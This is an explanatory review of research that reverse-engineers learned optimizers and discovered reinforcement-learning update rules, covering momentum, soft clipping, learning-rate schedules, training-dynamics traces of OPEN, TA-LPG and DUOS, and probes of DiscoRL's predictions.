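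The slow mode amplifies more but takes longer to change sign. If the gradient switches from 1 to −1 after both modes have settled, the fast mode falls to 0 at the next step and turns negative at the one after. The slow mode goes through 8, 6.2, 4.58 and so on, and keeps pushing the parameter the wrong way until it turns negative at the seventh step.

The slow mode is better at ignoring oscillations. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the slow mode settles into swings of about 0.53 and the fast mode into swings of about 0.67. The slow mode therefore responds 19 times as strongly to a steady gradient as to an alternating one, compared with 3 times for the fast mode. An optimizer that uses both modes can react quickly and still build up speed.

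### Four tasks and three tuned rivals

Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. The first was linear regression on randomly drawn problems, each with the same curvature everywhere. The second was minimizing the Rosenbrock function, $(1-x)^2 + 100(y-x^2)^2$, which has a curved valley with steep sides and a single minimum. The third was training a network with 8,577 parameters to separate the two interlocking crescents of points in a toy dataset called two moons. The fourth was training a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Only the MNIST gradients were noisy, because each came from a batch of 100 images.

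Each optimizer was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network, and its only input was the gradient. According to the *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, lifetimes lasted 200 steps, short enough to differentiate through without cutting them into pieces. Meta-training changed each optimizer's weights 5,000 times, using the average over 32 lifetimes each time, for a total of 160,000 lifetimes per optimizer.

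The rivals were momentum, RMSProp and Adam. For every combination of rival and task, the researchers tried 2,500 randomly chosen settings and kept the best, and they checked that the best never lay at the edge of the range. The learned optimizer had the lowest average score on all four tasks, over 64 test problems each. (How fair such comparisons are is a subject for a later section.)

That score, the meta-objective, was the training loss averaged over the whole lifetime, so it rewards early progress. Suppose one optimizer has a loss of 1 for 10 steps and 0.01 for the remaining 190, while another has a loss of 1 for 30 steps and 0.0001 for the remaining 170. The first averages about 0.06 and the second about 0.15, so the first scores better even though its final loss is 100 times higher. Something similar happened on linear regression, where momentum kept lowering the loss late in training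 and overtook the learned optimizer. The mechanisms below come from optimizers selected for reducing the loss quickly, which doesn't always produce the lowest final loss.

### Momentum

All four optimizers used momentum. On the first three tasks, the optimizer's memory moved to a single fixed point as training converged. Around that point, the memory states lay close to a line, and moving along the line shifted the update curve up or down, just as built-up momentum does. One or two modes produced nearly all of this effect, and in the Rosenbrock optimizer a single mode stood out.

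The simplified linear-regression optimizer described in the last section is the clearest case. One mode had separated from the others, and its eigenvalue and learning rate matched the best settings that the researchers found by tuning momentum directly. They could also calculate the best settings. For a quadratic loss whose largest curvature is $\kappa$ times its smallest, the classical result for the best momentum coefficient is

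$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}\right)^2$$

which is about 0.67 when $\kappa = 100$. Meta-training had found its own value for this task by trial and error, and the eigenvalue made it readable. By computing the eigenvalues at successive stages of meta-training, the researchers could even follow the two settings as they developed.

The MNIST optimizer was more complicated. Several of its modes shifted the update curve, so the researchers think it used momentum at several timescales at once. Another mode had an eigenvalue of about 1, so it hardly faded. Moving along that mode changed the slope of the curve instead of its height.

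### Soft clipping

The update curves flattened gradually as gradients grew, which is a soft form of clipping. The flattening began at about the same gradient size regardless of the memory's state. The linear-regression optimizer seldom received gradients large enough to reach the flat part of the curve, but the Rosenbrock optimizer often did.

On the Rosenbrock function, the slope in the $x$ direction is −2 at $(0, 0)$, on the valley floor, and −4,006 at $(-2, -1)$, a corner of the region from which training runs started. A learning rate that suits the valley would move the parameter far away from that corner. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that clipping lets the optimizer take large steps in the valley without diverging when a step lands on the steep sides.

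Some of this flattening was inevitable. The numbers in a GRU's memory have a limited range, so no gradient, however large, can produce an unlimited update. Meta-training could affect where the curve starts to flatten but not whether it does, so the presence of clipping alone shouldn't count as a discovery. The match between the flattening and the gradients of each task is better evidence that meta-training made use of clipping.

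On MNIST, the curve did more than flatten and actually turned back, which is the unexplained feature mentioned in the last section.

### Learning-rate schedules

People often change the learning rate during training according to a schedule, for example by raising it for a short warm-up and then lowering it. Two of the learned optimizers had such schedules, even though none of the learned optimizers received information about how far training had progressed.

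The researchers found them by feeding the optimizers only zero gradients. The parameter stayed still, as it should when its gradient is zero, but the memory still moved from its starting state to a fixed point. The memory could change without moving the parameter because it moved only in directions that the readout does not use. As the memory moved, the slope of the update curve changed.

A toy optimizer with two numbers in its memory can do the same. The first number, $v$, is an ordinary velocity that the readout uses. The second, $c$, starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% at every step, whatever the gradient. Let the state update be

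$$v' = 0.9\,v - (0.1 + 0.4\,c)\,g, \qquad c' = 0.98\,c$$

If every gradient is zero, $v$ stays at zero and the parameter doesn't move. But $c$ still changes with each step, which lowers the effective learning rate from 0.5 to about 0.15 after 100 steps.

The linear-regression and MNIST optimizers both had a warm-up followed by a decay. The researchers found no clear schedule in the Rosenbrock and two-moons optimizers. This kind of schedule depends on how many steps have passed, not on how long the run will be, so one that suits 200 steps could be quite wrong for 20,000.

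### Adaptation along an S-shaped curve

The learned optimizers also lowered their learning rates after large gradients. RMSProp and Adam do this by dividing by a running average, but the learned optimizers did it differently.

The researchers found the mechanism by holding the gradient at values other than zero, across the range that each task produced, and searching for the fixed point for each value. On the first three tasks, these fixed points formed an S-shaped curve in the memory. The points for small gradients lay in the middle, with those for large positive gradients along one arm and those for large negative gradients along the other. Each point was an attractor, meaning that the memory moves towards it for as long as the gradient stays at the matching value.

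The update curve became flatter along both arms, which means the effective learning rate is lower there. A few large gradients in a row move the memory out along an arm and so lower the learning rate. When the gradients shrink, the memory returns to the middle and the learning rate rises. Unlike clipping, which immediately limits the effect of a single large gradient, this mechanism changes the response to the gradients that follow.

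The lowest learning rates on the curve were close to the best fixed learning rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues think that momentum has to use a low rate all the time in case a large gradient turns up, whereas the learned optimizers can lower their rate when one does. For example, suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 in one part and 1 in another. Plain gradient descent diverges in the steep part unless its learning rate is below 0.02, but at that rate each step in the gentle part covers less than 2% of the distance to the minimum. A rule that could switch to a rate of 1 there would cover the whole distance in one step. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it by switching the adaptation off.

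MNIST was again the exception. With the gradient held at zero, the memory had a line of fixed points instead of a single one, and the slope of the update curve varied greatly along the line. This line corresponds to the mode with an eigenvalue of about 1. Because the memory can stay at any point on the line, the optimizer can keep a separate learning rate for each parameter without further input.

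### Different rates for different layers

The last finding applies only to the MNIST optimizer. The researchers grouped the digit network's parameters by layer and by type: weights, which multiply a neuron's inputs, and biases, which are constants added to the result. When they averaged the optimizer's memory within each group, the averages followed different paths. Biases had much lower effective learning rates than weights, and within each type, later layers had higher rates than earlier ones.

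The optimizer had no input that identified a parameter's layer or type, but it may have distinguished parameters by the size of their gradients. At the start of training, biases in the later layers had much larger gradients than weights did, so an optimizer that adapts to gradient size would treat the two differently. The researchers stress that this finding is correlational. Something else that varies with depth and parameter type could be responsible.

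| Mechanism | Linear regression | Rosenbrock | Two moons | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | One or two modes | One dominant mode | One or two modes | Several modes |
| Soft clipping | Seldom used | Much used | Curve flattens | Curve turns back |
| Schedule | Warm-up and decay | None clear | None clear | Warm-up and decay |
| Adaptation to large gradients | S-shaped curve | S-shaped curve | S-shaped curve | Line of fixed points |
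| Rates by layer and type | No | No | No | Yes |

### How much this explains

Most of these mechanisms have close equivalents among hand-designed optimizers. The novelty is mainly in how the learned optimizers carry them out, using one shared memory for jobs that people would give to separate formulas. The resemblance is reassuring but also a little suspicious, since researchers who compare curves with four familiar shapes are likely to find familiar shapes. However, the method can also turn up behaviour that fits none of the four, as it did with the backward-sloping MNIST curve.

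Maheswaranathan and colleagues say that they isolated specific mechanisms but lack a complete picture of how these fit together. On MNIST, for example, a parameter's learning rate depends on the internal clock, its recent gradients and where its memory lies along the line of fixed points. The simplified linear-regression optimizer is the only one whose behaviour they reproduced by running the extracted mechanism alone. We therefore don't know how much each mechanism contributes to the other optimizers' advantage, or whether the list of mechanisms is complete.

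The eigenvalues also describe the optimizer only near a fixed point. The memory approaches one as training converges, but the meta-objective gives most weight to the early steps, when losses are high and the memory may be far from a fixed point. The update curves avoid this problem because a researcher can draw them for any memory state.

And these were easy cases. The optimizers were small, received nothing except the gradient, and were each meta-trained on a single narrow task.

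### Larger optimizers

Little later work seems to have applied the full method to larger optimizers. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, also used eigenvalues, but those of the learner's parameters and not of the optimizer's memory. Their aim was to design an optimizer that doesn't diverge. In the simplest case, a learner has one parameter with its minimum at zero and a loss of curvature $c$. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by the sum of a fixed rate $\alpha$ and a learned number $p$, so each step multiplies the parameter by

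$$1 - (\alpha + p)\,c$$

If $c = 2$, $p = -0.05$ and there is no fixed rate, the factor is 1.1 and the parameter grows without limit. Adding a fixed rate of 0.1 lowers the factor to 0.9, and training converges. Harrison and colleagues built such a term into their optimizer, STAR, along with two other stabilizing changes. After meta-training on one task, STAR could train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The analysis helped them build a better optimizer, but it did not show what algorithm the trained network had learned.

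VeLO would be much harder to analyse than the optimizers in the 2020 study. For each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's weights), it has a recurrent network with 512 units, which generates the weights of a tiny second network that updates the individual parameters. The inputs include the training loss and the fraction of training completed. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, studied its behaviour by recording the length of its steps on three models. Step lengths differed by up to six orders of magnitude, even between tensors in the same model, and showed signs of a warm-up and a decay that nobody had programmed. The MNIST optimizer behaved similarly, but the mechanism may be different. Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO, using the approach of the 2020 study, among their open questions.

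Other recent optimizers have a memory that is easier to analyze but an update rule that is harder to analyze. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) replaces the recurrent memory with running averages like those in momentum and Adam. Three of them average the gradient over different timescales. The decay rates of the averages give these timescales directly, so there is no need to search for them in a Jacobian. The learned part is a small network, with 8 units per layer, that turns the averages into an update.

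That small network has many inputs, however. *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes the inputs to optimizers of this type: the gradient, the parameter's value, momentum, the average of squared gradients, summaries of that average for each row and column of the tensor, and products of several of these. The optimizer then divides each input by its typical size across the tensor. To draw an update curve, a researcher must decide what to do with the other inputs, some of which change when the gradient does. For most of the weights, Celo2 also adjusts the updates of a whole matrix together. The change to one weight then depends on the gradients of the others, so no curve for a single weight can describe it fully.

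Moudgil and colleagues used ablations to study Celo2. On a language model with 30 million parameters, a simpler version of Celo2 reached a validation loss of 3.81. The loss was 4.13 when they halved the number of units per layer to 4, and 4.42 when they stopped randomly rescaling the learner's parameters during meta-training. These ablations show which design choices matter, but not what the trained network computes. Celo2 would be worth studying more closely, because meta-training took only 4.5 GPU hours and the optimizer still worked on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Goldie and colleagues also used ablations for OPEN, meta-training 17 optimizers for each design feature they removed.

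A student project suggests that broader meta-training may make an optimizer's strategy harder to recognize. In *Investigation of self-learned zeroth-order optimization algorithms*, Schüttler (2022) applied the questions of the 2020 study to optimizers that receive function values but no gradients. He plotted their paths across two-dimensional test functions. One optimizer, meta-trained on a single function with four peaks, searched in a circle until it reached the foot of a peak and then climbed with ever smaller steps. He could not identify a clear strategy for the two optimizers meta-trained on all the functions. They seemed to recognize each function from the first few values and jump to where its best point usually was. The project covered only a handful of optimizers, and studying paths is a weaker method than analysing the memory, but paths are available for any optimizer, whatever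 its inputs. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) examines the updates that learned optimizers make during training.

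## What does watching a learner train under the rule reveal?

Training-dynamics tracing shows what a rule does over a learner's real lifetime, whereas update curves and fixed points show what it would do with a gradient that a researcher chooses. The researcher trains a new learner with the rule and logs chosen quantities at every update. These can include the learner's parameters, the size and direction of each update, its predictions, how random its actions are, and its behaviour, such as how often it cooperates with another player. Tracing doesn't require access to the rule's memory, so it works for rules of any size or form.

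### Why a trace shows only correlation

A log of update sizes is easy to misread. Suppose gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 trains the toy learner with loss $\theta^2/2$, starting at $\theta = 1$. The first update has size 0.1, the second 0.09 and the tenth about 0.04. The updates shrink because the gradients do, while the learning rate stays the same. Someone who logged only the update sizes might wrongly conclude that the rule lowers its learning rate, as the MNIST optimizer in the last section did. Logging the gradients too would prevent this mistake here, by showing that the ratio of update to gradient stays at 0.1.

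Most cases are harder because the rule changes the learner, and the changed learner then produces the rule's next inputs. If two quantities rise together during training, either one could be causing the other, or progress on the task could be causing both. To find out which, a researcher has to restart training from the same point with one thing changed and compare the two runs.

Researchers usually also trace tuned hand-designed rules on the same task to see which features are unusual. They average the traces over many runs.

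### Large early updates and broken symmetries

*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* compares recurrent optimizers, built like the one from 2016, with Adam, Lion and SGD with momentum. SGD is gradient descent on small batches of data. The researchers meta-trained the recurrent optimizers on networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which learned to recognize MNIST digits in runs of up to 200 steps. They used three versions of the network, each with a different activation function.

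Their main measurement relies on a symmetry. In a network with ReLU or the similar Leaky ReLU, doubling a neuron's input also doubles its output. If we double the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it, the network still computes exactly the same function. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and the gradient has to satisfy

$$\langle \nabla_{w_1} f, w_1\rangle + \langle \nabla_b f, b\rangle - \langle \nabla_{w_2} f, w_2\rangle = 0$$

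where $w_1$ and $b$ are the incoming weights and bias, $w_2$ holds the outgoing weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

For example, suppose a network has an incoming weight $w_1 = 2$, an outgoing weight $w_2 = 0.5$, no bias, and a loss of $(w_1 w_2 - 3)^2/2$. The gradient is −1 for $w_1$ and −4 for $w_2$, and $2 \times (-1) - 0.5 \times (-4) = 0$. Plain gradient descent always obeys this constraint. Lion can break it because it keeps only the signs. If it raises both weights by $\alpha$, the sum is $2\alpha - 0.5\alpha = 1.5\alpha$. The researchers used the absolute value of this sum to measure how far an update breaks the symmetry.

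The learned optimizers mostly broke the symmetries more than SGD and Adam did. Their symmetry breaking was strongest at the very start of training, when the loss was falling fastest. Lion's grew more gradually and reached higher values later.

To test whether symmetry breaking helps, the researchers penalized it in the meta-training objective. Stronger penalties produced optimizers that trained networks more slowly, including most types of network not used in meta-training. The researchers also blended the updates of SGD and Lion. A larger share of Lion brought both more symmetry breaking and faster training.

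However, neither experiment isolates the effect of symmetry breaking. The measure is proportional to the size of the update, so an optimizer can halve its penalty by halving its steps. The learned optimizers also made their largest updates at the start of training, and the distribution of their update sizes only slowly came to resemble Adam's. A penalty that discouraged large early steps would slow training even if symmetry played no role. Dividing the measure by the length of the update would have helped to separate the effect of symmetry breaking from that of step size. Blending in Lion also changes the size and direction of the updates in many ways at once.

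The study also measured noise, the difference between the update from one batch of data and the update from all the data. The noise in the learned optimizer's updates had fewer extreme values than the noise in the gradients it received and, for most of training, than the noise in the updates of SGD and Adam. Yet the learned optimizer's updates varied more from batch to batch than those of any other optimizer, and SGD's varied least. The learned optimizer seems to suppress rare extremes while responding strongly to ordinary differences between batches. This fits the soft clipping that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found, although a trace cannot confirm that clipping is the cause. The absolute numbers depend on details of the set-up. When the researchers changed how they scaled the images, their index of extreme values shifted by about 0.4, a large change given that most of their estimates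 lay between 0.4 and 1.

Traces also help compare much larger optimizers. Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on ImageNet, a large image-classification task, for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the runs in its meta-training. They plotted norms, which measure overall size, and found that Celo2's changed during training much as AdamW's do, while VeLO's changed in a more complicated way. They attribute VeLO's pattern to its meta-objective, which counted only the final loss. This is plausible, but Celo2 also normalizes its updates, and the traces alone don't show which difference matters.

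### What LPG's agents learn to predict

In reinforcement learning, a trace can include the agent's predictions as well as its parameters. An LPG agent's predictions are 30 numbers with no assigned meaning, so Oh and colleagues watched how these numbers developed. They gave an agent a nearly optimal policy in a small grid world that LPG had not seen in meta-training, then held the policy fixed while LPG updated the predictions. Fixing the policy also fixed the true value of every state, which made the predictions much easier to interpret.

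Some of the 30 numbers became large around the squares with positive rewards, and these large values then spread to neighbouring squares. True values have a similar pattern, since a square next to a reward is worth almost as much as the reward itself. Oh and colleagues took this as a sign that the predictions carry information about future rewards and that LPG uses them for bootstrapping. The design of the meta-training supports this reading, because LPG updated its agents after every 20 time steps, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. Information about a distant reward could reach an early state only if the predictions carried it from one 20-step segment to the next.

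The researchers then tested how much information about value the predictions contained. They collected predictions from many grid worlds and trained a small network to calculate a state's true value from its 30 predicted numbers. A small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of another system is called a probe. They tested the probe on ten grid worlds not used in training. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the single value estimate from TD($\lambda$), a standard bootstrapping method.

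Both methods had learned with a discount factor of 0.995. At that discount, the probe on LPG's predictions was almost as accurate as the one on TD($\lambda$)'s estimate. At lower discount factors, down to 0.9, LPG's predictions were much more informative than TD($\lambda$)'s estimate.

A single value cannot contain this extra information. With a discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.78, the same as an immediate reward of 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distant reward is worth only 0.005, while the immediate one is still worth 0.78. Someone who knows only the value at 0.995 can't tell which of the two rewards is coming. LPG's predictions must therefore contain something about when rewards arrive as well as how large they are.

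Oh and colleagues also checked that the predictions converge. They started two sets of predictions from different random values and let LPG update both. Across 128 grid worlds, the two sets became almost identical on average. The predictions therefore came to depend mostly on the environment and the policy rather than on their starting values.

These results come from small grid worlds with a fixed policy. In an ordinary lifetime the policy keeps changing, so the predictions have to follow a moving target, and they may lag behind it. The probe also shows only that the information is present. LPG might update the policy using all of it, or only a small part. (The next section describes similar work on DiscoRL's predictions.)

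### Training progress, depth and inactive neurons in OPEN

OPEN takes training progress, layer depth and neuron inactivity as inputs. Goldie and colleagues traced separate OPEN optimizers on four simplified Atari games and on Ant, a simulated walking robot, with 16 runs each. They compared OPEN with hand-designed optimizers and a learned optimizer called No Features, which received only gradients and momentum.

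OPEN's updates stayed roughly constant in size while the agent's parameters grew, so the updates shrank relative to the parameters during training. For example, if a parameter grows from 0.1 to 1 and each update is 0.01, the relative change falls from 10% to 1%. Someone who logged only the updates would have seen almost no schedule.

The random noise that OPEN adds to the agent's parameters also declined relative to the size of the parameters, as expected if exploration is most useful early on. On Ant, OPEN used very little noise from the start. The most interesting trace comes from Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration. The agent receives a small penalty each time it moves right and a large reward only if it moves right every time. An agent that chooses randomly between the two actions has about a one in a thousand chance of success if the task requires 10 moves, and about one in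 a million if it requires 20.

OPEN added more noise in larger versions of Deep Sea, although it had no input for their size. It did so even in versions with 30 to 50 moves, after meta-training on versions with at most 26. Size may have affected the noise indirectly, through the gradients or the agent's parameters, but the trace doesn't show how.

Goldie and colleagues also compared OPEN's updates with the current gradient and with averages of past gradients over six timescales. The updates were usually most similar to an average with a timescale close to the one that worked best for Adam. The similarity tended to rise and then fall during training. They suggest it fell because OPEN came to rely more on its own memory, but a growing influence from any of its other inputs could also explain the fall.

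Inactive neurons are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where the agent has to keep learning new things as its experience changes. A ReLU neuron that always outputs zero passes back no gradient, so an ordinary optimizer has no signal to revive it. OPEN's random noise could revive it by changing its incoming weights. The share of inactive neurons under OPEN quickly fell to zero in three of the four games, all except *Freeway*. In every game, OPEN left fewer inactive neurons than No Features did.

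Goldie and colleagues suggest that OPEN removes inactive neurons only when they limit the agent's performance. They proposed this after the fact to explain the one game that didn't fit the pattern, and they did not test it. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make strong claims about OPEN's behaviour because it has so many components.

Their ablations provide somewhat stronger evidence. They used a shortened version of *Breakout*, with 64 test runs for each optimizer. Removing the input for inactivity sharply lowered returns and left many more neurons inactive. Removing the input for layer depth also lowered returns and increased inactivity, and removing the inputs for training progress lowered returns.

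An ablation of this kind runs a new search and produces a different rule, so it shows that an input helps the outer loop find a good optimizer, but not what the finished OPEN optimizer does with that input. For layer depth, the ablation is the only evidence. It suggests that treating layers differently is useful, but we don't know which layers OPEN changes faster.

### Rules that know when training will end

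The original LPG and LPO received no information about how long training would last. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes versions that do, called TA-LPG and TA-LPO. Both receive the fraction $n/N$, where $N$ is the total number of interactions the agent will have with its environment and $n$ is the number it has had so far. TA-LPG also receives the logarithm of $N$.

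The researchers traced the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how random its actions are:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

Entropy is about 1.39 when four actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always takes the same action. Under TA-LPG, entropy fell more slowly when the planned training was longer, but it reached a similar minimum in all but the shortest runs. In longer runs, the agent's updates were also smaller on average and grew more slowly. Under the original LPG, entropy followed the same schedule whatever the length of training.

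This comparison is closer to an experiment than most traces are. Suppose one agent will train for 1,000 steps and another for 8,000. At step 500, both have had the same amount of experience, and the planned length can affect them only through the inputs to the rule. If all other settings are the same and the entropy under TA-LPG differs systematically at that point, those inputs must be the cause. LPG acts as a control because it lacks them.

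The adaptation also affected performance. Agents with long planned runs typically did worse at any given step than agents with short ones, but ended with higher returns. On one task with sparse rewards, TA-LPG reached its best performance in an eighth of the training that LPG needed. Adding a learning-rate schedule to LPG by hand made no significant difference.

This behaviour depended on the meta-training method as well as the inputs. When the researchers meta-trained TA-LPG with meta-gradients instead of evolution strategies, the size of its updates still changed during training but followed nearly the same schedule for every planned length, and returns were lower. The meta-gradients covered only a short window of updates, so they provided little information about whether early exploration improved returns at the end of a lifetime.

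For TA-LPO, the researchers also inspected the rule itself at the beginning, middle and end of training. They plotted how its objective would push an action's probability, depending on the action's advantage and how far the probability had already moved. At the beginning, the rule placed no limit on making good actions more likely, but if a bad action had already become much less likely, it pushed that action's probability back up. At the end, the rule placed no limit on making bad actions less likely, but if a good action had already become much more likely, it pushed that action's probability back down.

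The researchers describe this as a change from optimism to pessimism. Early in training, the objective also tended to raise the probability of whatever action the agent had tried, which encourages exploration, but by the end it tended to lower that probability. In many environments, TA-LPO overtook PPO only late in training, as one might expect from a rule that explores for longer. But the search used only one game, *Space Invaders*, with a fixed length of training, so some details of the schedule may be specific to that game.

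### A rule that changes its opponent

A discovered rule for games between two learners provides a clearer test of a trace. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DUOS, a rule meta-trained to optimize the agent's rewards over a whole lifetime. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour to influence what the other player learns.

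One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A lifetime consisted of 50 matches of 20 rounds, and both players updated their policies between matches. DUOS's policy contains five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

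After each match, a meta-network with 14,881 weights updates these probabilities. For each of the five situations, it receives how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated, the agent's probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's own payoffs, but not the opponent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues tracked DUOS's play against a naive learner, which takes one gradient step after each match to improve its own expected reward, as if DUOS's policy were fixed. At first, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

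The trace looks like opponent shaping, but DUOS might simply have found one good policy that makes any naive learner cooperate, in which case the changes along the way would be incidental. The researchers tested this by taking DUOS's policy from the last match and holding it fixed from the first match of a new run. The naive learner started with the same policy as before. They repeated this for 128 lifetimes with each of five separately meta-trained rules.

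| Measure | DUOS keeps changing its policy | Final policy fixed from the first match |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Opponent's reward per round, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The two runs began with the same opponent and differed only in DUOS's policies, so the sequence of earlier policies, and not the final policy alone, must have made the opponent cooperate. The original trace showed only that one player's policy changed while the other became more cooperative.

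A likely explanation is that DUOS first rewarded cooperation and then exploited it. A naive learner adjusts its policy towards whatever earns more reward against its opponent's current policy, so cooperation presumably earned more at some stage. Once the naive learner was almost certain to cooperate, it may also have been slow to change back. Its policy is a logistic function, whose slope at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The slope falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same incentive to defect would change the policy much less at 0.99. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to freeze DUOS's policy after the opponent has become cooperative and measure how long the cooperation lasts.

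When DUOS played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and in 99.8% towards the end. It had behaved quite differently against the naive learner with the same weights, so it must have been responding to its experience with each opponent. Copies from separate meta-training runs also learned to cooperate with each other, so the two players did not have to be identical.

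The meta-training helps explain this cooperation. Two-fifths of the initial meta-training consisted of games between copies, in which the search credited both players with their average reward. That average is 3 when both cooperate and 2.5 when one exploits the other. The outer loop therefore directly favoured cooperation between copies, while against naive learners it favoured DUOS's own reward.

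In the Coin Game, a trace was enough to identify what the rule did. Two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes one of theirs. The game has too many states for DUOS to adjust each one separately, so it outputs only a multiplier $\alpha_c$ between −1 and 1 for each of nine situations, defined by which coins the players last took. REINFORCE, a classic hand-designed policy-gradient method, computes a term $A\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$ for each action, where $A$ is the estimated advantage, and changes the policy along the sum of these terms. DUOS first multiplies each term by the $\alpha_c$ for the situation in which the agent acted, so it is the same as REINFORCE when every multiplier is 1.

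Lee and colleagues found that all the multipliers stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. The discovered rule had become REINFORCE, with no sign of opponent shaping. They think this was probably because the rule could only rescale REINFORCE's updates. The multipliers were also close to their upper limit, so the search might have produced larger ones if the limit had been higher.

### Hidden computation and situations never run

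DUOS is unusually easy to interpret in the Coin Game because it outputs only nine numbers. For most rules, several computations could produce the same trace. For instance, OPEN's relative updates could shrink because of its input for training progress, its memory or its input for the parameter's current value. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by giving OPEN a false value for training progress and leaving everything else unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fixed-policy test shows that DUOS's changing policy causes the opponent to cooperate, but not how the meta-network computes the changes.

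Traces also cover only the situations that researchers run. During meta-training, the learned optimizers in the symmetry study trained networks for at most 200 steps. In longer runs, the loss began to rise after about 500 steps on two of the three types of network, so a 200-step trace would not have shown the rise.

Changing the opponent can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues used the version of DUOS from the prisoner's dilemma to play Chicken, in which each player either swerves or drives straight on, and both get nothing if neither swerves. DUOS averaged 3.51 points per round against a naive learner and 2.92 against copies of itself. Against SHAPER, another meta-trained agent, which keeps driving straight, DUOS did not give way either, so the two mostly crashed and DUOS averaged 0.07.

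## What have probes and ablations shown about DiscoRL?

Tracing a learner doesn't show how the rule computes its updates, so DiscoRL's developers also took measurements inside the agent and the rule (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, October 2025). They discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus 46 other environments. They analysed Disco57 in the paper but released the weights of Disco103, so outsiders have mostly tested Disco103.

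### Five outputs and their targets

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs.

| Output | What it depends on | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi(s)$ | State | Meta-network |
| Prediction $y(s)$ | State | Meta-network |
| Prediction $z(s,a)$ | State and action | Meta-network |
| Action value $q(s,a)$ | State and action | Hand-designed formula |
| Auxiliary policy prediction $p(s,a)$ | State and action | Hand-designed formula |

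The vectors $y$ and $z$ have no assigned meaning, but $y$ describes a state as a whole, while $z$ can differ between actions. In Disco103, $y$ has 600 numbers, twenty times as many as an LPG agent predicts.

The meta-network reads a short segment of experience, which includes the agent's outputs, its rewards and whether an episode ended. A recurrent network goes through the segment backwards, from the last step to the first, and produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$ for each step. A second recurrent network keeps a memory that lasts from one update to the next throughout the agent's lifetime. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, gives the agent's loss in simplified form:

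$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the same kind of distance as in LPG's update, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$. With this kind of loss, the push on each output is proportional to the gap between target and prediction. If the agent gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the target is 0.7, the push is proportional to 0.2. To discourage the action, the meta-network only has to set a target below 0.5. It doesn't need to compute an advantage, although it could.

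DiscoRL uses a hand-chosen target for $q$ that comes from Retrace, a published bootstrapping method, so the search did not have to discover value learning. It therefore had less reason to turn $y$ and $z$ into a second value function, which matters for the analyses below.

The learning rule Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The score is an average over the middle half of the results. The rule also worked on games outside its meta-training and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 NetHack competition. Discovering the rule took 64 hours, using 128 agents and 1,024 Google TPU cores.

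### What the predictions contain

The first analysis looked at when the predictions become confident, meaning that their entropy is low. If we turn 600 numbers into a probability distribution, its entropy is about 6.4 when all the entries are equal, and about 1 when one entry has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions often became confident shortly before a large reward, or before the agent developed a strong preference for one action.

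The predictions $y$ and $z$ seem to anticipate important events, but the timing alone can't show that they contain anything that an ordinary value estimate doesn't. A value estimate also rises before a reward, and both it and the predictions could be responding to the same object on the screen.

The second analysis used input gradients to measure which parts of the screen affect each output. An input gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, and it is large where a slight change in the pixel would change the output most. In the shooting game *Beam Rider*, the gradients of the discovered predictions were concentrated on distant enemies, while the policy and the value depended on other parts of the screen. This is better evidence that the predictions are not a copy of the value, and distant enemies are relevant to what will happen in a few seconds.

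Input gradients describe only the effect of very small changes, so a region with no gradient may still matter. For example, if an output is $\max(0, x - 5)$ and the input $x$ is 4, the gradient is zero, but raising $x$ to 7 would change the output from 0 to 2. The gradients are also those of the agent's network, not the meta-network. They show which inputs one agent learned to use when trained with the rule on one game, and the results might differ in another game.

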